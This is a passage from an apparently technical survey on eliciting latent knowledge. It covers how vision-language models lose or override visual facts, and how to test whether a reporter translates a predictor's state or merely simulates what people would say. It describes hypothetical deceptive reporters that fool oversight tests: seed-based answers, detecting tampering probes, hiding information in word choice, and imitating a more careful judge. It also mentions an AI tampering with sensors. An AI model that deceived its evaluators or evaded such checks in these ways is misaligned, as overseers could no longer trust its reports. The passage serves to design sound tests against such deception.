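V-JEPA-LM is the most complete case so far, because Kim and colleagues both found where the knowledge was lost and repaired the loss. Their 540 speed questions come from 180 clips. Each test video shows one clip twice, with one copy above the other, and the question is whether the upper copy moves faster than the lower one, slower, or at the same speed.

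Software sets each copy's speed by varying how much of the clip is spread over the 32 frames. If the upper copy covers four seconds of action and the lower one only the middle two, the upper one moves twice as fast. Swapping them reverses the answer. The labels therefore come from the way the video was made. Kim and colleagues checked similar training videos by measuring how much the picture changed from frame to frame. The copy labeled faster always changed more.

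They trained two systems with about 2 billion parameters on the same frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. One learned from ordinary captions and questions. The other learned from the same mixture plus altered clips, which made up about 6% of its examples. After 8,000 training steps, the scores were:

| Stage | Ordinary training | With altered clips |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the frozen encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
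| Probe on the adapter's output | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Probe at the answer position | 47–54% | 96% from layer 18 on |
| The system's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

Chance is 33.3%. All versions of a clip went into either a probe's training set or its test set, so no probe was tested on a scene it had trained on.

With ordinary training, the adapter passed on nearly all the speed information, but much of it never reached the answer position, and what did arrive had almost no effect on the answer. The system gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time. This differs from the direction failure in LLaVA-Video, where information about direction reached the answer position almost intact.

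More text about timing would probably not have helped. Even without the altered clips, about 1.6% of the examples in one version of the mixture contained words such as "faster" or "slow motion." When Kim and colleagues replaced the altered clips with existing questions about timing, the speed score was 36.1%. When they instead used clips that ran forward or backward and asked the system which direction each one ran, it learned to answer correctly 95.9% of the time, but its speed score was still only 34.6% at the end of training.

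### How the altered clips are built

Kim and colleagues used software to make 509,000 examples from public videos. Each example uses one of fourteen kinds of change, and the change determines the answer to a question. A clip of someone opening a rice cooker becomes a clip of someone closing it when played backward. An object that moved left moves right when the clip is mirrored. They also joined two events to ask which came first, repeated an action four times to ask for the count, and cut clips short to ask whether the action was completed.

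Nobody has to annotate the new clips, but some questions still depend on people's earlier labels. A reversed clip can be labeled "closing" automatically only if somebody has already labeled the original "opening." The speed questions don't need these earlier labels.

The generator draws the examples so that each scene appears equally often, on average, with every possible answer. It also balances other clues, such as the length of the correct option and the probability that a language model assigns to each option without the video. For 29% of the examples, the training data also contain a counterfactual pair, the same clip with a different answer. The speed examples have no such pairs and rely only on the balancing.

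### Why the shared content cancels

Take a clip of a door opening and its reversed copy, in which the door closes. As before, c is the average of the two clips' features, d is half their difference, and g is the vector of weights. Let m = g·c be the contribution of the shared scene and δ = g·d the contribution of the change. The log-odds for "opening" are then m + δ for the clip and m − δ for the copy. The correct answers are "opening" and "closing," so the loss for the pair is

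L = log(1 + e^−(δ + m)) + log(1 + e^−(δ − m))

Reversing the sign of m only swaps the two terms, and each term is convex in m (its graph curves upward). So for any δ, the loss is lowest at m = 0, where the shared scene has no effect on the answer.

| m | δ | Log-odds for "opening," clip | Log-odds for "opening," copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
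| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.25 |

The top row has the values from the earlier example, in which the system answers "opening" both times. If the training data contained only the original clip, the loss would have only the first term, and raising m would reduce it just as well as raising δ. The system could simply learn to answer "opening" for scenes like this one.

A single training step has the same tendency. It changes g by a multiple of

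(a − b)c + (a + b)d

where a and b are the probabilities that the system gives to the wrong answer for the clip and for the copy. Before the system has learned anything, both are 0.5 and the content term vanishes. In the top row of the table, a is 0.08 and b is 0.82, so the step is proportional to −0.74c + 0.89d. If c and d point in unrelated directions, this lowers the weight on the scene and raises the weight on the change.

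If c and d point the same way, training can't adjust m and δ separately, so some dependence on the scene remains. Without explicit pairs, the content also cancels only on average. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how much of the squared log-odds came from the change. On the speed questions, the change accounted for 2% after ordinary training and 98% after training with altered clips.

Explicit pairs still seem to help. Kim and colleagues trained two more systems on equal numbers of altered clips, one on a set that kept clips from the same scene together and the other on a set that used each scene only once. The system trained with pairs got both versions of a speed question right 96.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the other system, even though neither set contained explicit pairs about speed.

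### Why SigLIP gained little

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP, an image encoder trained by matching pictures with text. No stage scored above 40% on the speed questions, with or without the altered clips.

SigLIP processes each frame separately. Playing a clip backward gives the same feature vectors in the opposite order, so no single vector contains any sign of the direction of time. Changing the speed selects different frames, which does change the vectors, but the change depends on what is in the scene. A language model can't learn one direction in feature space that means "faster" if there is a different one for every scene. To measure this, Kim and colleagues used

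κ = ‖E[y d]‖² / E‖d‖²

where E is the average over videos and y is +1 or −1 for the direction of the change. If all videos' features move by the same vector, κ is 1, and if they move in random directions, it is about 0.001. For changes of speed, κ was 0.0016 for SigLIP and 0.080 for the V-JEPA encoder. Averaging the change over just eight pairs gave a direction that classified new V-JEPA clips as normal or half speed 66.3% of the time. With SigLIP it was right 50.0% of the time, which is chance.

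SigLIP's features contain some information about speed. A probe that could compare frames, and only had to tell normal from half speed, scored 73.5%. By the end of training with altered clips, the language model on SigLIP answered 55.7% of the speed questions correctly, apparently because it had begun to work out the speed by comparing frames. The language model on V-JEPA answered 98.7% correctly. The SigLIP model also gained almost as much as the V-JEPA model on questions about the order of events, which can be answered from the sequence of frames alone.

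Han and colleagues found a similar divide. Their probe for telling forward clips from backward ones scored 85.0% and 88.8% on two V-JEPA encoders, but between 49.5% and 50.7% on three encoders that process frames mainly one at a time. One of the three was DINOv2, which learned without text, so training on text can't be the only cause of the low scores. It does seem to matter, though, because InternVideo2 scored 81.1% before it was trained to match text and 49.5% afterward.

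### What this repair requires

Altered clips can teach a system to answer a question only if the alteration determines the answer. The method works well for questions about speed, direction, order and number. Editing the SmartVault's footage cannot establish whether the stone is a diamond, because the software cannot determine what was in the room. People could stage and document real swaps, but only ones they can think of and carry out.

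Training on the labels also rewards the system for matching the fact, f, while a direct translator should report the predictor's best guess, g. After training, the system was right about speed more often than the probe on the encoder, so its answers must sometimes differ from what the probe reads from the features. The result is a strong classifier that uses the predictor's features and answers in words. When the predictor is wrong, this training would push the system to correct the error if the features allow it, and the user would never learn about it.

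### When the picture contradicts expectation

A strong language prior can outweigh the evidence from the features, and several studies in 2026 looked for this inside vision-language models. Most of these models use image encoders trained with text, so the results are better evidence about how language models handle visual information than about predictors trained without text.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. The models favored the color in the picture in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and the object's usual color, such as yellow for a banana, in the rest.

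To test whether the models had encoded the blue, the researchers compared each model's internal state for an altered picture with its state for an ordinary one. The average distance was about the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong, with ratios from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. Distance could reflect any difference between the pictures, so the researchers also trained linear probes to detect the color itself. A tenth of the way through each language model, these probes scored above 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures the model got right and those it got wrong.

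They then applied the model's final output step to the earlier layers, which gives a score for each candidate word at every layer. When the picture's color had the higher final score, it overtook the usual color between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Across seven models, the size of the final lead correlated strongly with the success rate (0.85), while the strength of the encoding did not (0.20). The first correlation is nearly true by definition, since they counted a success whenever "blue" outscored "yellow" at the last layer. The more informative finding is that the encoding was equally good when the answers were wrong.

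Larger models did better. InternVL2 went from 58% with 8 billion parameters to 87% with 26 billion, and Qwen2-VL from 75% with 7 billion to 96% with 72 billion.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested counting with 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and an edited copy with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it gave the same number for the edited copy.

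They trained a probe at every layer to read the count. Among the wrong answers that matched the familiar count, they looked for a middle layer where an accurate probe gave the true count a probability above 50% before the familiar count took over. They found one in 49.8% of cases for this model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. So in many cases the true count was available in a middle layer, but the model still answered with the familiar one. There is no such evidence for the other half of the smaller model's errors of this kind, where it may have failed to count.

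Even the positive cases call for some caution. The probes were small nonlinear networks, which can compute more of the answer themselves than linear probes can, and searching dozens of layers gives many chances for an accidental match. Comparing the ordinary and edited pictures within each pair gives firmer evidence. In the smaller model, the change in a probe's reading from the ordinary picture to the edited one predicted the change in the final scores poorly at layers 12 to 23, but well from layer 24 on.

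An easier test needs no access to the model's internal numbers. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts solved examples into the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5," and then asks about a three-legged peacock. If the examples correct the error, the model could already count legs, but patterns learned in training had overridden the count. If they don't, the model probably lacks the ability.

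With 16 examples, the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rose by 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectations but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy on ordinary pictures should also have risen substantially. On counting, accuracy rose by 29.4 points for the unusual pictures and fell by 6.3 points for ordinary ones, so some of the gain may come from examples that make unusual numbers of legs seem more likely. The test was also less useful with small models. With the 8-billion-parameter version, examples lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on unusual pictures that tested which way an object was facing.

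### Taking the picture away

The blank-image test shows how much a system can answer from the language prior alone. Researchers ask the same questions with a blank picture or no picture, and compare the scores with the normal ones.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave six open models questions about 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks. The models got 40% to 69% of the original questions right with the pictures, but only 5% to 9% without them. Answering these questions clearly requires the picture, so the normal scores can't be mostly guesswork. For video, Kim and colleagues repeated the middle frame of each clip so that nothing moved. On six sets of questions about speed, direction and camera movement, the average score of their 2-billion-parameter model fell from 95.0% to 37.9%, close to chance.

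A drop in the average doesn't show where any particular answer came from. If a model answers "yellow" both with and without a picture of a blue banana, the answer probably came from the prior. But if the banana were yellow, a model that reads pictures perfectly would also answer "yellow" both times. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the picture, labels the answers that seem to rely on the prior, and sets out to test whether probes can detect them from the model's internal state.

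The wording of an answer is not enough to tell whether a model used the picture. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), models that receive no picture often describe one anyway, with details that would justify their answer. The descriptions in their written reasoning were not noticeably different from those based on real pictures. Just mentioning the benchmark's name raised the models' accuracy significantly, which suggests that they had learned its patterns.

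Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures gradually instead of removing them. Across twelve benchmarks, between 28.7% and 48.1% of a model's answers stayed the same through all seven levels of blur, even though the last level erased the outlines of objects. On RePOPE, which asks whether a certain object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that models can get credit on the benchmark for answers that don't depend on visual detail. A less worrying possibility is that the model answers "no" whenever it can't make out the object. It would then keep all its earlier "no" answers, most of which were right.

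None of these tests can separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because a human simulator also needs the picture.

### From scores to a diagnosis

Each diagnosis applies to only one kind of fact. At the end of ordinary training, the V-JEPA system was still at chance on speed but answered 92.4% of questions about camera movement correctly. Questions with several steps may need a probe for each step, because a failure at any of them could produce the same wrong answer. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, give the example of naming the furniture to the right of a white refrigerator, where a system has to find the refrigerator, check its color, find what is next to it and name that.

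The table below assumes that the probe's labels come from the world. If researchers didn't train the probe needed for the middle column, other evidence can take its place. For instance, Han and colleagues located the loss in the Q-Former by replacing it with another adapter, which restored the answers.

| Probe on the predictor | Probe after the adapter | The system's answers | Diagnosis | Example |
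|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Never encoded, or not in a form that the probe can read | Speed in SigLIP: no stage above 40% |
| High | Near chance | Near chance | Lost in the adapter | Direction of time in InternVideo2 with a Q-Former: 81.1% from the encoder, about 50% in the answers |
| High | High | Near chance | Reaches the language model but has no effect on the answer | Speed in V-JEPA with ordinary training: 86.7%, 83.5%, then 33.7% |
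| High | High | Wrong, and the same as without the picture | Overridden by the language prior | Blue bananas called yellow, with the color readable inside the language model |
| High | High | High | Expressed in the answer | Speed in V-JEPA with altered clips: 86.8%, 91.2%, then 92.8% |
| Near chance | Near chance | High | The probe is too weak, or the prior supplies the answer; a blank-image test can tell which | A banana called yellow because bananas usually are |

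## Testing whether the answers follow the predictor or the describer

Probing each stage of a system can show where it loses a fact, but not where a correct answer came from. Researchers can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator only on clips where the predictor and the describer disagree, and such clips may be rare.

### Why overall accuracy can't decide

Suppose the describer answers "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" for 1,000 clips from the SmartVault and is right about 950 of them. The predictor's best guess is right on 940 of those 950, and on 40 of the 50 that the describer gets wrong.

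| Clips | Describer | Predictor | Perfect human simulator | Perfect direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 40 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Overall, the simulator scores 95% and the translator 98%. On the 50 clips that the describer gets wrong, they score 0% and 80%.

An overall gap of three points can easily disappear. A direct translator that garbles 3% of its answers at random also scores about 95%, although it still gets 78% of the 50 clips right. A simulator scores 98% if it imitates a more careful describer who gets 980 clips right.

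If the answer key consists of the describer's own answers, the ranking reverses, and the simulator scores 100% while the translator scores 95%.

A direct translator must repeat the predictor's 20 errors, so an interface that gets all 1,000 clips right is not a direct translator. An interface could do this by computing the fact itself from the predictor's features, as V-JEPA-LM partly seems to have done with speed.

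### Clips where an instrument proves the describer wrong

One way to tell the candidates apart is to check the fact with an instrument that depends on neither the footage nor the predictor. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so a thermal probe on the pedestal would show which stone is there. The tester uses the instrument's readings to find clips that people get wrong, then scores the interface only on those clips. In the example, a score near 0% suggests a human simulator, and one near 80% suggests a direct translator.

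An interface that answers yes or no at random gets half of these clips right, which is much better than a perfect human simulator, so the tester has to check that the interface does far better than chance on the other 950 clips.

The describer's mistakes must also be ones that people would make again. If someone pressed the wrong key, a human simulator, which predicts what people usually answer, will be right about that clip. If 20 of the 50 wrong answers are slips like this, the simulator would score 40% on the 50 clips, and the tester might mistake it for a poor translator. Asking several people about each clip and keeping only the clips that most of them get wrong removes most of this problem.

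A more serious problem is that the interface may simulate a *better* describer. Christiano and colleagues discuss a scheme in which a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people watching the footage. The operator knows what happened and can supply the true answer, much as an instrument would. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong.

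An interface that copied this observer would fail the test, but one that checked for all hundred weaknesses would pass without reading the predictor's state. It would still be reasoning from the actions and the footage with human concepts, so it would go wrong whenever a plan relied on a physical effect that people don't know about. A high score therefore shows that the interface isn't just simulating the describers who took part, but it could still be simulating more careful ones.

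### Whose errors the interface repeats

Comparing errors can expose the more careful simulator. This test needs the describer's answers and an estimate of the predictor's best guess that doesn't come from the interface, for instance from a linear probe whose training labels came from the world. The tester looks at the clips where the two disagree and calculates how often the interface's answer a matches the predictor's guess g instead of the describer's answer d:

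F = (number of clips with a = g and g ≠ d) / (number of clips with g ≠ d)

In the example, the predictor and the describer disagree on 50 clips. F is 1 for a perfect translator, 0 for a perfect simulator and about 0.5 for guesswork. An interface that always gives the true answer gets 40/50 = 0.8, which looks like a slightly unreliable translator. To tell these apart, the tester also needs the true answers:

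| Interface | Right where only the describer is wrong (40 clips) | Right where only the predictor is wrong (10 clips) | Right where both are wrong (10 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Direct translator | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the true answer | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Guesses | About 20 | About 5 | About 5 |

In the middle column, the interface's wrong answers are evidence that it follows the predictor. An interface that guessed between two answers would repeat all ten of the predictor's errors only once in 1,024 tries. Questions with more possible answers give stronger evidence per clip. With ten options, two unrelated wrong answers match only about one time in nine.

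The weak point is the estimate of g. Real disagreements between the predictor and the describer are so rare that small errors in the probe can change F a lot. Suppose the probe misreads the predictor on a random 2% of clips. This adds 19 false disagreements from the 950 clips where the two agree and hides one of the 50 real disagreements. The tester counts 68 disagreements, but a perfect translator matches the probe on only 49 of them, so F falls from 1 to 0.72.

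The predictor and the describer may also make the same error because a clip is dark or blurred, which can mislead almost any classifier. To check for this, the tester can train a separate model that never receives the predictor's features. If that model repeats the predictor's errors as often as the interface does, the shared errors are poor evidence that the interface is translating the predictor's features.

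### Replacing the latent state

The most direct test changes the predictor's state without changing anything a person could see. The tester finds two clips that people describe the same way, one with the real diamond and one with a glass copy that has a slightly different glint. While the interface answers a question about the first clip, the software replaces the predictor's latent state with the one from the second clip. This is an interchange intervention, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines as fixing variables to the values they would take for a different input.

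The test keeps the footage the same but replaces the latent state from the diamond clip with the one from the glass clip. A direct translator changes its answer from "Yes" to "No." A human simulator answers "Yes" both times, because the describer's answer hasn't changed.

The SmartVault's reporter could receive the footage separately from the rest of the predictor's state, but many real interfaces receive only the latent state. For those interfaces, replacing the whole state is the same as showing the second clip. The test still works if people give both clips the same answer, or if the tester replaces only the part of the state that encodes the kind of stone.

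Two controls make the result much more informative. First, swapping states between two clips of real diamonds should leave the answer unchanged. Second, a swap from diamond to glass should also change the predictor's own forecast, so that the next frames show the glint of glass. The Othello researchers made the same kind of check as this second one. Without it, the tester can't rule out having changed something that the predictor never uses.

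A changed answer can still mislead, because a state assembled from parts of two clips may be unlike anything the interface received in training and may simply make it malfunction. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. After ordinary training, V-JEPA-LM usually gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy, but only because it ignored speed. An unchanged answer is evidence for a human simulator only if the interface matches people on questions where people's answers vary.

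### What feedback can and cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding answers in training can't guarantee a direct translator, so this testing is necessary.

A causal influence diagram can represent the situation. It is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. The agent observes some of the variables and answers a question about another variable, Y. An evaluator, E, judges what the right answer is, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that judgment and 0 otherwise.

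An *honest* agent, like the direct translator, gives the value of Y that is most probable given its own world model and observations. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator will probably believe, like a human simulator, but the evaluator need not be a person. A *robustly capable* agent earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution of situations being considered.

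The theorem about mistakes in training starts from a definition. If o is what the agent observes, the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* when, for some question and some training distribution,

argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o)

Here argmax_y gives the most probable value, so the condition is that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that under this condition every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

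For example, suppose that, given the glint, the probability that the stone is glass is 0.9, while the probability that the evaluator will answer "diamond" is 0.95. The average reward is 0.95 for answering "diamond" and 0.05 for answering "glass", so the agent with the highest reward answers "diamond" even though its own best guess is glass.

Random slips don't have this effect. If the evaluator identifies every stone correctly but presses the wrong button 3% of the time, it will answer "glass" with probability 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.876, and the honest answer still earns the most. For the same reason, a concept bottleneck copies correlated label errors but mostly ignores random ones.

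The second theorem covers the case where the evaluator is always right under the training distributions but would be wrong under some other distribution. The goal of giving the answer most likely to be true and the goal of matching the evaluator then lead to the same answers throughout training, but to different answers afterwards. An agent with the second goal is robustly capable in training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce it.

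The paper's title is stronger than this result. The theorem establishes that training *may* produce a simulator, but it gives no estimate of how likely that is, and it would still hold for a strategy that nearly always produced an honest agent. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an algorithm is indifferent if, as far as developers can tell, it might output either agent. Real training favors some solutions over others with the same score, and in practice it matters which ones it favors.

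Christiano and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity might favor a translator over a simulator, because a translator needs only the correspondence between human concepts and the predictor's state, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But a larger predictor can make that correspondence more complicated without making people any harder to simulate, so the simulator may eventually become the simpler of the two. They are more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made.

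#### The assumptions

Several assumptions probably make honesty easier to guarantee here than in practice. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. The agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Every question is about the value of one variable, and the agent answers with a single best guess. The evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption Friedl and colleagues themselves call overly optimistic.

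The theorem on learnable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward, and that the best policy depends on the distribution of situations. Even then, it holds only for almost all such environments.

Real interfaces are least likely to meet the assumption of robust capability. An aligner or a linear probe is far from an optimal agent and might be too simple to learn the describer's mistakes. But this simplicity gives little protection against mistakes that follow a simple feature, like those of the labeler who wrote "boat" wherever there was water.

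The same paper proves a more encouraging result. If what an agent observes is enough to determine the fact, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct, so the honest answers are exactly the true ones. With a predictor that good, rewarding true answers would reward honesty. The most useful column in the comparison of errors, clips on which only the predictor is wrong, would also be empty.

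#### What remains open for methods that look inside

In this setting, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy to each distribution, and the reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe. The theorems therefore don't cover training that also rewards or penalizes an agent's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work. Such training could select a translator over a simulator even if both gave identical answers to every training question. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that some information beyond behavior seems necessary.

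The theorems also do not limit tests after training. Two interfaces that agreed on every training clip may still respond differently when someone replaces the latent state.

### Reporters that would pass a test without translating

Methods that look inside the model can also fail. A contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals for training an honest reporter and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals into families and describes, for each family, a bad reporter that would satisfy its proposals. These reporters are hypothetical, and most of them assume that simulating a person is much easier than translating what the predictor knows, but they are still useful for finding weaknesses in a test.

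Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person watching a clip would be 90% sure that the diamond is still there. The reporter converts the state into an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, answers "No" if the number is above 0.9, and otherwise answers "Yes." Its answers vary with the state but are unrelated to the information the state encodes.

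This defeats a latent swap that only counts how often the answer changes. When the tester swaps the state of a diamond clip for that of a matching glass clip, a perfect translator changes its answer from "Yes" to "No" every time. The seed reporter changes its answer 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and half of those changes are from "No" to "Yes". The control swap between two real diamonds also exposes the seed reporter, because its answer should never change but again does so 18% of the time. The instrument test would expose it too, because it is right only 10% of the time on clips where people are 90% sure of the wrong answer.

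Latent swaps that rely on a search fail against a cleverer reporter. One proposed test searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question. It then reruns the rest of the predictor's computation and checks whether the reporter's other answers fit the change. For example, if the reporter now answers that the diamond is gone, it shouldn't also answer that the vault is secure.

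The bad reporter monitors one fixed part of the computation. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered it, the reporter interprets the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone," and simulates a person who answers on that assumption. The search will find this alteration because it is tiny, and the resulting answers will all be consistent with one another. Using complete states from real clips should give such a reporter fewer signs of tampering to detect. The predictor's forecast is another safeguard, because it would probably still show the glint of a diamond when the reporter's answers imply that the diamond is gone.

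A third family of proposals depends on continuity. In one example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames. A translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a simulator suddenly switches from "No" to "Yes" because a person could no longer notice the screen. A tester might therefore change the latent state in small steps and take a sudden switch to indicate a simulator.

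The small-step version of the latent swap fails if the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, because inserting "not" changes the state only slightly but reverses its meaning. Even a perfect translator's answers would then change suddenly. The version that exchanges states from clips with known facts avoids this problem.

The instrument test also has a counterexample. One proposal trains a reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge H(M) who is more careful than any in the training data but can still be fooled by a good enough trick. Such a reporter passes the test on every clip where the instrument shows that the existing judges are wrong. Comparing errors could reveal it, because there is no reason to expect an imitation of H(M) to repeat the predictor's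 own mistakes.

Adding instruments such as a thermal probe doesn't solve this, because the AI system could tamper with them too. The Alignment Research Center is mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent such tampering. Simulated scenes have known answers and no sensors to corrupt, but a reporter that translates correctly in a simulation might not do so in the real world.

Other proposals measure how much information the answers carry about the predictor, for example by training a second AI to reconstruct the predictor's activations from them. The reporter can pass the simplest version by encoding information in its choice of words, a problem that also defeated Varma and Kumar's proposal. Even if its wording is strictly limited and its answers must be consistent with one another, the reporter can still choose among all the stories that a person would find plausible. It could encode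 information in claims about the dark side of the moon, which no other answer would contradict. Answers that carry information about the latent state therefore show translation only if they carry it in their ordinary meaning.

Some entrants wanted to search the reporter for a model of human judgment. A scrambled simulator would defeat this search, because recovering the model from it could be harder than learning one from scratch. The instrument test, the comparison of errors and the latent swap don't depend on recognizing anything inside the interface, so scrambling alone doesn't help the interface pass them.

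A reporter can also combine a translator and a simulator. If a predictor gradually develops a new representation of the world, training might keep the existing translator for the old representation and add a simulator for the new one, because that is easier than learning a second translation. Passing a test on familiar scenes would then give no evidence about how the reporter answers in scenes where the predictor uses its new representation.

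Most of these bad reporters are a concern because training would reward them for passing the test. If the test is kept out of training, training doesn't reward an interface for developing a code or monitoring a signal to pass it. This protection weakens if developers train many interfaces and keep the one with the best test results, since that also selects for passing.

### Can some reading always be found?

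A more basic objection to the whole project is that the predictor's state has no single meaning, and that with enough freedom one can read almost any set of answers into it.

Philosophers have faced this problem in debating what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states. Critics replied with triviality arguments, claiming that such mappings are far too easy to find.

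For the SmartVault, each of the 1,000 clips produces a slightly different latent state, so a lookup table can match those states to any list of 1,000 answers. The predictor agrees with the describer on every clip under one table and disagrees on every clip under another. If both tables are legitimate ways to read the predictor's states, a human simulator also counts as a translator. Restricting the reading to a linear probe doesn't help with so few clips, because 1,024 features are almost always enough to fit any 1,000 yes-or-no answers exactly.

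A table of actual runs, however, contains nothing about what would happen if the state were different. Geiger and colleagues make this the core of their reply. Let L be the network, H a simpler account of what it computes, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the matching intervention on the simpler account. If τ translates the network's states into those of the account, then

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

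Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the terms of the simple account must give the same result as making the matching intervention on the simple account directly. A latent swap tests whether this holds in one case.

The requirement is still too weak if τ can be any map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild conditions, such as different inputs always producing different internal states. In practice, researchers transform the network's state h with a reversible map φ, replace the part that is supposed to hold the variable, and transform the result back with φ⁻¹. They then count how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

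Sutter and colleagues tried this on language models with random, untrained weights. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people, which an untrained model can't do. With a flexible enough map, the swaps still had the predicted effect 100% of the time, so the effect evidently came from the map rather than from anything the model had learned. A tester who trains a flexible map to locate "the kind of stone" in a predictor's state could likewise get perfect results from latent swaps, even if the predictor encodes nothing about stones.

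The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, but this can exclude real knowledge. For example, a predictor might have one feature for whether the stone *looks* like a diamond and another for whether its look is deceptive.

| Looks like a diamond | Look is deceptive | Really a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

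These two features fully determine the result, yet no weighted sum with a cutoff gets all four rows right. Geiger and colleagues give a similar example, a small logic circuit with no separate variable for one of the facts it depends on. Reversibly relabeling the circuit's variables gives that fact its own variable. Banning nonlinear maps would miss such facts, but allowing all of them would let in the tables. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to balance the two risks.

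Testing for generalization partly solves this problem, and Geiger and colleagues argue that questions of this kind are best studied in connection with it. The tester fixes the reading on one set of clips, then uses it to predict the answers, the forecasts and the effects of swaps on new ones. A reading that is only a lookup table for the original clips will fail, because it has no entries for the new ones. The new clips must include some on which the predictor and the describer disagree. People's answers are fairly predictable, so a reading based on them will also generalize well to ordinary scenes.

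Another check is to run the same test on an untrained copy of the predictor, similar to the shuffled-weights check on ESM-2's features. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language model trained. So even if some map always exists, its simplicity can still be evidence when compared with the map an untrained network needs.

Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be those where translating a concept is more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter could then easily make up the structure its evaluators are looking for. Their most hopeful idea in 2021 was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A translator's answers might fit this expectation because the predictor has strongly connected variables for the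 two moments, whereas a simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that people will find coherent. A method that could trace these reasons would favor answers whose consistency comes from the predictor, but Christiano and colleagues say they can't yet define what a reason is.
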